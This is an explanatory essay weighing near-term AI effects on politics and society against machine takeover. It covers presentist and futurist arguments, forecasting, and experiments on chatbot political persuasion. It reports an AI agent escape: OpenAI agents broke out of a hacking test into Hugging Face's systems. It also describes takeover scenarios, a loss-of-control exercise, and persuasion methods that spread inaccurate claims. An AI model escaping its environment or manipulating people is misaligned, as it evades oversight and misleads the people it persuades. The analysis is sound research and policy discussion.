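# Near-term AI effects on politics and society through 2030, and how to weigh them against machine takeover

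## What do "near-term effects" and "machine takeover" mean, and how did they become rivals?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people would need judgement or learning, such as recognising a face, drafting a letter or guessing who will repay a loan. For at least a decade, some people have worried mostly about what AI is doing to politics and society now, or will do within a few years, while others have worried mostly that AI systems will escape human control altogether. Money, research time and government attention are limited, so the two worries have come to look like competitors, and the people who hold them sometimes argue bitterly.

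*Near-term effects* here means effects of AI on politics and society that are happening now or can be expected by about 2030. For example, many American judges use proprietary software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Crawford and Calo (2016) cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. These errors affect identifiable people, and journalists with the right records can count them.

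*Machine takeover* is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans go extinct. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes a society that comes to rely on AI to run its water and electricity and gradually loses control over both. In the extreme case, which Sætra and Danaher consider improbable, a runaway system destroys humanity, for instance through the chemicals in the water supply.

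Such stories usually involve *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Many also assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. *Existential risk* is broader than takeover and means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause either without AI.

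Most of the near-term effects on politics come through three channels. One is the *influence operation*, an organised effort to shift public opinion or behaviour, usually with a hidden sponsor or hidden coordination. In January 2024, for instance, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

*Algorithmic infrastructure* means the ranking, search, chatbot and decision systems that people use to get information and institutions use to make decisions. It includes the court software and the "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study that Crawford and Calo cite, the maps made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime.

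*Commercial data networks* are the apps, advertising exchanges and data brokers that collect, combine and sell personal data. In a 2013 study that Crawford and Calo also cite, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up ads for a criminal-records search than searches for names associated with white people.

Other near-term effects lie partly outside politics. One is job displacement, which AI had begun to cause in some sectors by 2016, according to the study panel of AI100, a Stanford University project that reassesses AI every few years. Another is the intimate deepfake, a sexual image of a real person generated without their consent. The United States made publishing such images a federal crime in May 2025.

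### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers usually call the two concerns "near-term" and "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared definitions of these terms and found that they mix timing with other distinctions. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, an issue that exists today and grows far worse with better AI would be both.

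Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: does the issue come from AI systems that exist now, or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: are the consequences immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
- *Certainty*: how well do people understand the issue, and how much of it is speculation?
- *Extremity*: is the researcher interested in harms of every size, or chiefly in very large ones?

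All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, but how new a system is doesn't determine how long its damage lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone connect certainty and extremity more with motive. The two help explain why one person studies loan decisions and another studies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). These motives conflict because the largest imaginable harms tend to be the least understood.

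Placing any issue on these dimensions takes some guesswork, as Prunkl and Whittlestone concede. The placements below are rough and open to dispute.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court software wrongly flags defendants as likely to reoffend | Present | Mostly immediate | High: investigators have counted errors | Grave for the person, limited in scale |
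| Data-hungry apps change what people expect to keep private | Present | Possibly generations | Mixed: the collection is visible, its lasting effect is conjecture | Possibly a whole society |
| A grid controller abler than today's fails and cuts off power for days | Somewhat more advanced | Days or weeks | Low to moderate | Large, but recoverable |
| AI systems take lasting control from humanity | Much more advanced | Permanent | Low, and heavily disputed | The greatest possible |

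The apps in the second row are hard to classify as either near-term or long-term, because the technology is already here but its effects may outlast everyone now using it. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether today's algorithmic systems could also deepen inequality in ways that nobody can later reverse. They place most of their own research in this category, the lasting effects of present AI, and say that others have neglected it. They suggest that one reason is the vocabulary, since a researcher who has learned to sort issues into "present harms" and "future AI" has no obvious place for the future effects of present AI.

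The vocabulary also leads people to misread each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and that it was therefore not a threat worth worrying about. He was criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued for taking the danger seriously. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom's argument never required superhuman AI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and whether it could achieve anything yet, which a survey about dates could not settle.

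### How the dispute grew, 1965 to 2023

The fear of machine takeover is nearly as old as AI research. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. After early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and many came to see talk of thinking machines as bad for the field's reputation.

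For a while, the same studies covered both concerns. In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a panel with three subgroups, which covered short-term disruption, the long-term pace and control of AI, and ethics and law. Eric Horvitz, then the association's president, went on to found AI100. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) lists the topics he proposed for it, including privacy, democracy and freedom, and "loss of control of AI systems".

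AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (September 2016), described life in a typical North American city fifteen years ahead and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its panel reasoned that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to in the near future. It added that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, but that is a much stronger claim, and the absence of such machines in 2016 does little to support it. The panel was also optimistic about most near-term effects, although it warned that predictive policing might lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people. The eight domains it studied ranged from transport to entertainment but did not include elections or news.

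Ryan Calo, a law professor, had sat on that panel. A month later he and the researcher Kate Crawford published a much less optimistic article in *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals, courtrooms, banks and hiring offices were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its sustained effects on the people subject to it. They argued that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from this problem. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, and ask whether anyone should build it at all.

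Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had colonised the planet. The remark, which people still quote, appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. By 2017, Ng was arguing that hype about evil robots was covering up a more serious issue, the loss of jobs (Lynch, 2017).

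Baum called the two sides *presentists*, who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and *futurists*, who think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. He found it ironic that many futurists start from the same principle as opponents of racial bias in sentencing, that all lives count equally. These futurists extend the principle to people not yet born and conclude that today's sentencing bias matters little compared with the whole future.

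The dispute became front-page news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

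Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already responded to the March letter and the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by urging readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. Calo replied to the extinction statement that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, the decay of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. In June a *Nature* editorial urged readers, in its headline, to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. It described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and suggested that they helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. The philosopher Huw Price objected in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between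 them. Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms is an empirical question, but in 2023 both sides mostly just asserted an answer.

Some writers now predict takeover before 2030. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems escape human control in the late 2020s. Many experts reject these forecasts. For anyone who accepts them, the "much more advanced" systems in the last row of the table are only a few years away, and the harm is still permanent, uncertain and extreme, as the rest of the row describes. Ng's comparison with Mars fails on these dates, because it assumed that takeover was far off. Crawford and Calo's main complaint applies whatever the date, because a defendant with a wrong score is still harmed by it even if something worse may happen soon.

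### People who fit neither camp

By 2023 journalists and many participants were describing two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of each in order to challenge them. According to the stereotypes, people in AI ethics care about bias and inequality, think the problem is rooted in society and consider the technology overhyped, while people in AI safety care about extinction, think the problem is technical and believe the hype.

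Many people don't fit either description. Someone can think both that very powerful AI is close and that the concentration of power in a few AI companies is a danger to democracy. Bristow and colleagues mention other groups that the two-camp picture leaves out, including open-source developers, computer security specialists, regulators, people in poorer countries and the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. The labels "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading, because biased policing is a safety issue for the people police stop, and a duty to protect future generations is an ethical claim.

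Some people openly hold both concerns. Baum remarked in 2018 that some AI experts supported both the presentist and the futurist claim. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. A few months after the pause letter, Brauner and Chan (2023) took the danger of catastrophe seriously and also defended attention to present harms in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in *Time*. Bristow and colleagues add that the supposed camps support many of the same policy proposals and that both believe technology companies usually do not take their responsibilities seriously. These accounts from people who know the field show that the combination exists and has prominent defenders, but they do not measure how common it is.

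Baum would instead separate researchers who want to develop AI for its intellectual interest from everyone who wants it to benefit society. The first group regards AI's consequences as someone else's job. The second includes both people who investigate court software and people who theorize about takeover, which makes them allies with different priorities, whichever decade they worry about.

Not everyone wants the alliance. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, says that people who campaign on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the campaign, along with *longtermism* (the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of the present), to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Critics like these think even a shared list of risks concedes too much.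 Bristow and colleagues also trace the divide partly to a factual disagreement, which goodwill will not remove. People near the safety stereotype generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that humans cannot control at all, while people near the ethics stereotype think the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible.

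## Why do some argue that the effects of the next decade should come first?

Some critics of talk about AI takeover want near-term effects to come first. Others only want those effects to get serious attention as well. The two demands need different arguments. If court software wrongly flags defendants, that is a good reason to fix it, but it doesn't follow that fixing it matters more than preventing a takeover.

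Advocates tend to present one combined case, which contains at least five premises:

- Researchers have documented present harms.
- Forecasts get less reliable with distance.
- Governments can test policies against present harms and correct them.
- Identifiable companies and agencies are responsible for present harms.
- People harmed now have claims that gains for future people do not cancel.

A reader can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates algorithmic systems, draws on most of them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write on its behalf that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus. That sounds like a case for addressing near-term effects as well as long-term risks. But they also call the resources behind long-term thinking "outsized"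 and conclude that attention belongs on accountability for the systems people are building now, which is much closer to saying that near-term effects should come first.

### Harms that researchers have already documented

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that the foremost concern should be suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies are known to make possible. For example, governments can use facial recognition to track people and limit their freedoms, and anyone can generate a video of an event that never happened. All four writers are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely but not impossible. They support some research on the risk but oppose making it a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

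However, relying on documented harms favours whatever has already happened, and nobody can document human extinction. Documentation gives people a reason to act on a harm, but it does little to show how that harm compares with a larger one that may or may not come. This premise therefore mostly supports addressing near-term harms as well as extinction. To argue that near-term harms should come first, Richards and colleagues add, without offering data, that attention is finite and that a focus on extinction weakens work on known harms, while a focus on known harms does not weaken work on extinction.

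A near-term risk is not necessarily a documented one. In a September 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that some widely predicted near-term risks, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, "have not materialized". But the spread of AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users, surprised most observers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, part of the near-term agenda rests on forecasts too.

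The premise is stronger for deciding what the law should forbid. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict activity because of anticipated harm than because of demonstrated harm. They think the justification should be stronger still when the restriction falls on people who did not cause the harm, or when officials bypass normal lawmaking. This argument gives demonstrated harms some priority in legislation but none in research, because studying a possible danger restricts nobody.

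### Forecasts that get worse with distance

Richards and colleagues argue that unknowns grow exponentially as people forecast further into a fast-moving field, so planning around remote scenarios is impractical. A bad forecast can also lead to bad policy. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense against an uncontrollable AI, but they could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. Loi and colleagues add that probabilities for AGI are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin tosses.

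The *Noema* essay also gives a reason to think waiting is safe. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before a superintelligent system could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and the construction of data centres. Each step would take years and be visible, and people could intervene at each one. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints and think society can give extinction risk higher priority if it starts to pass them.

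However, distance in time is only one source of forecasting error. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions for 2026. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. They conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than social impact, and that what AI will do to society in three to five years is "anyone's guess". One forecaster's record is thin evidence, but if the pattern is general, it weakens the argument that the next decade should come first because it is easier to foresee. How capable AI systems will be in 2030 may be easier to predict than how they will affect elections that year. Giving priority to what is easier to foresee would then favour harms that are happening today over all predicted harms, including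 near-term ones.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal whose argument also appears on the website of the legal research institute LawAI, recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. It assumes that there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution arriving within ten years, and that what this AI will be able to do is profoundly uncertain. For example, a government can hire people who understand AI without knowing which scenario it will face.

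The checkpoints have two weaknesses. First, an automated economy matters for getting rid of humans, but takeover requires only lasting control, which an AI system could in principle have while people still ran the power plants. Second, Richards and colleagues say the best defence against an AI manipulating people into working for it is to fight the AI-assisted scams and manipulation that already exist. That is sensible advice, but nobody knows whether defences against today's scammers would hold against something much more capable.

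Preparation can also take longer than the time between the warning and the danger. If learning to control a technology takes twenty years, and the first unmistakable sign of danger comes five years before the danger itself, the work has to start fifteen years before the sign. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presents this argument from two people who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted research to start, because they thought a good outcome would probably require several decades of research and coordination.

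Some evidence suggests that preparation is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes exercises from April and June 2025 in which participants acted out a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models. Such exercises can't measure how many years it would take to fix any gaps they expose.

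The difficulty of forecasting is therefore a reason to put near-term effects ahead of detailed plans for remote scenarios. It is a much weaker reason to put them ahead of general preparation, and it is no reason at all for anyone who has good grounds for thinking that takeover is close.

### The exchange over Etzioni's survey

The dispute about distance had an early test in 2016, when Oren Etzioni asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%:

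| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| After 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted most of these experts as unworried.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had never asked researchers about a threat. Nick Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni counted him as unworried although he was worried.

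They argued mainly that concern about superintelligence does not depend on its arriving soon. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change that lie more than 25 years ahead. They also pointed out that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

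The climate comparison refutes the claim that a distant danger deserves no attention. It doesn't show how likely takeover is, because in 2016 climate scientists had a measured trend and a well-understood mechanism, and researchers on takeover had neither. Rutherford's mistake is a single striking case, and AI has its own history of predictions that failed in the other direction. Etzioni apologised for quoting a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still held that claims about AI risk should rest on data. Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case on whether to work on the problem at all, but they did not try to show that it should come before present harms.

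### Why inventions take so long to change society

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for thinking there will be time to adjust. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but to come slowly, even if AI systems keep improving fast, because a new capability has little effect until people and institutions have worked out how to use it.

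They divide the process into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates them with software. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Second, companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Third, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's example is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software tailored to each user.

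Each stage has its own speed limit. Products have to become reliable. Prospect magazine mentions hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Users have to learn what a product is good for. Institutions may have to change their rules, which can be extremely slow. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

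Narayanan and Kapoor support this with data on use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Both figures are now old, and the use of thinking models jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. A company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with one change to its product, but such a change can't reform how a hospital works.

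If AI causes harm mainly when people deploy it, then governments, firms and professions have many chances to shape the outcome, and they should concentrate on deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would remain true even if AI systems began improving themselves, because the obstacles lie outside the systems. In September 2025 they considered the field nowhere near self-improvement. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving self-improvement would make this more likely. By May 2026, they agreed in *AI as Normal Technology* that there was mounting evidence that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

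The thesis does not really argue for putting present harms first, and its authors have shifted their writing from present-day effects to the medium term. But someone who accepts the thesis still has good reason to address present harms. In a review on the site Jotwell, a law professor points out that the argument does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

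It also has a gap concerning takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". An AI system that escaped its developer would not need to either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, which was nothing like a takeover, but it did not depend on organizations such as hospitals or law firms adopting AI.

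Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to takeover is separate from their economic argument. They think that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right aims, and that this is not particularly hard. They say a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Slow adoption is a weak reason to put takeover second, although it is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment.

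### Policies that people can test and correct

Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, companies responded by paying people to report security flaws, repairing their software faster and using automated tools to find weaknesses before attackers did. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general approach *resilience*, meaning the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and they want governments to invest in it for schools, hospitals and power grids.

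In a smaller example, AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots' safeguards against misinformation around regional elections in Germany and national ones in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise regional candidates. A company can correct this, and researchers can repeat the test. It is much harder to tell whether a policy against takeover is working, because a year without a takeover could mean either that the policy succeeded or that there was no danger.

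The reply is that trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They compare Yann LeCun, who thinks developers can manage the dangers through gradual improvement and countermeasures, with Roman Yampolskiy, who says existential risks allow "no second chance". Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, but the comparison shows that LeCun's approach depends on people being able to recover, which Yampolskiy says they could not do from an existential failure.

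Being able to correct a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame a slow policy process with too many points at which someone can block a decision. Some work on takeover, meanwhile, does get feedback, because researchers can already check whether an AI system manipulates its users without being designed to. Richards and colleagues support that work because it is useful now.

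This premise supports "near-term first" better than the other four do, at least as a guide to where the next unit of effort should go. A funder who can see whether a programme works will waste less money. But the premise favours work where progress is measurable and failures are recoverable, including some research on control. It gives little guidance on how much to spend on preventing a failure that could happen only once.

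### Who is responsible?

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, and that treating them as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that use them for their own purposes. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applies the same criticism to the Hugging Face intrusion, which headlines described as machines going rogue. Khlaaf says that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

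Khlaaf may well be right about the negligence, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the agents are. A zookeeper who leaves a cage unlocked is to blame, but the tiger is still dangerous. Rehak also explicitly limits his argument. He says that the results of AI systems are primarily the product of design decisions "as long as there is no AGI", but most people who worry about takeover are worried about what happens after AGI arrives.

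Loi and colleagues make a related charge, which they call *technological determinism*. They argue that many people in the debate treat AGI as inevitable instead of as something that citizens might choose or refuse. As a result, people discuss how to align superintelligence with human values, and no longer ask which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints. As evidence, Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI".

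The charge of determinism is fair against anyone who says that AGI is coming whatever people do, but not against everyone who fears takeover. Loi and colleagues' example of gloomy determinism is an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which demands that governments shut down AI development. Someone who demands a shutdown must think it is possible. Dafoe and Russell describe the danger as deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, so the danger depends on what people choose to deploy. Loi and colleagues also think that companies find long-term risk convenient because it doesn't threaten their current business, but a ban on training larger models would threaten it.

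So the premise that companies should be held responsible supports addressing near-term harms as well as takeover, rather than first, because it applies to both biased software and escaped agents. Regulators do have a practical advantage with present harms, since they can investigate a named firm over something that has already happened, but it is not always clear who is to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of the social effects of technology as the result of complex interactions that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

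### Rights that future gains do not cancel

Suppose a court keeps using software it knows to be biased, because the money for a replacement would do more good in research on AI control. Most people would find this outrageous even if the calculation were correct. Loi and colleagues explain this with a rights-based moral view, in which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They want governments to use assessments that compare the risks to fundamental rights, state the limits of the method and include a wide range of views. They also have a separate, wider objection to multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes.

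But an appeal to rights doesn't favour the near term merely because it is near, since the people a takeover would harm have rights too. If a takeover came within ten or twenty years, most of them would be people alive now. Loi and colleagues also accept that future individuals matter and that people should take steps to leave them a decent world.

Rights are also more useful for forbidding actions than for setting priorities. They require the court to stop using the software and the company not to sell it. A foundation that pays for research on takeover instead of an audit of the court may be choosing poorly, but it violates nobody's rights. The premise does support putting near-term harms first for an institution that is itself violating rights, and a forecast of catastrophe doesn't excuse further violations. Everyone else must choose which harms to help prevent, and for them the premise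 supports working on near-term harms as well as takeover, not necessarily before it.

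## How well does conversational AI persuade people about politics?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not materialised, referring to real campaigns. Researchers have directly tested the narrower question of whether a chatbot can change someone's political views at all. In their experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moves opinions noticeably, at least among people paid to take part. How this could affect an election is much less clear, because most voters would never have the conversation.

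### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. They first ask participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI instructed to argue for the power stations, while the control group chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. Everyone then rates their agreement again.

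Effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 51, the effect is 7 percentage points (pp). The control group matters because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the gap should come only from the conversation.

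A 7 pp effect on this scale does not mean that 7% of people changed sides, since many may have moved a few points without crossing the middle. Other experiments count the share of people who support a policy, where a 7 pp effect does mean seven more supporters in every hundred people. Comparing the two kinds of result directly would be a mistake, even though they use the same unit.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

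*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven, which took about nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word argument by an AI instead of chatting with it. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than its written message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Talking was about 40 to 50% more effective than reading. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

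Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasion. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 percentage points further than the August 2024 version, which was about the same size. That difference came from *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text.

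Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, using records of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 pp to the persuasiveness of openly available models, but only 0.63 pp to that of the leading companies' models. One open model, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 pp to 9 pp, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a chatbot about as persuasive as that leading commercial model, without any company's safeguards restricting its use.

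Instructions mattered too. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 pp, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.60 pp. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", a patient exchange of questions and personal experiences.

The models' claims were often wrong. The researchers used an AI model to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

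This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to make up its facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 percentage points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, while getting almost 30% of its claims wrong.

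### Personal data adds little to the argument itself

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI became only slightly more persuasive when it tailored its arguments to each person, a tactic many people have feared. They gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than 1 point in any version.

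Earlier studies had found similar results on personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that giving GPT-4 personal data did not make its messages more persuasive by a statistically significant amount. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the results on conversation above. The *Levers* experiments are probably the better guide here because they had enough participants to detect smaller differences.

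These experiments tested what to say to someone who is already listening. A campaign can also use data to decide whom to approach, which the experiments did not test. That topic belongs to the discussion of commercial data networks.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

A chatbot that moves people by 10 percentage points may be no more persuasive than a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 participants chatted without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

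| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The lead in the last row comes from one experiment and the others from a pooled analysis, so the two columns do not add up to exactly the same AI effect in every row. 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

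The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, an obvious advantage over the debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims tended to persuade more.

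So the experiment provides no evidence that AI argues better per word than a champion debater. That is only limited reassurance, because people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down. The design somewhat handicapped the humans, who could not paste in prepared answers as a campaign worker could. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

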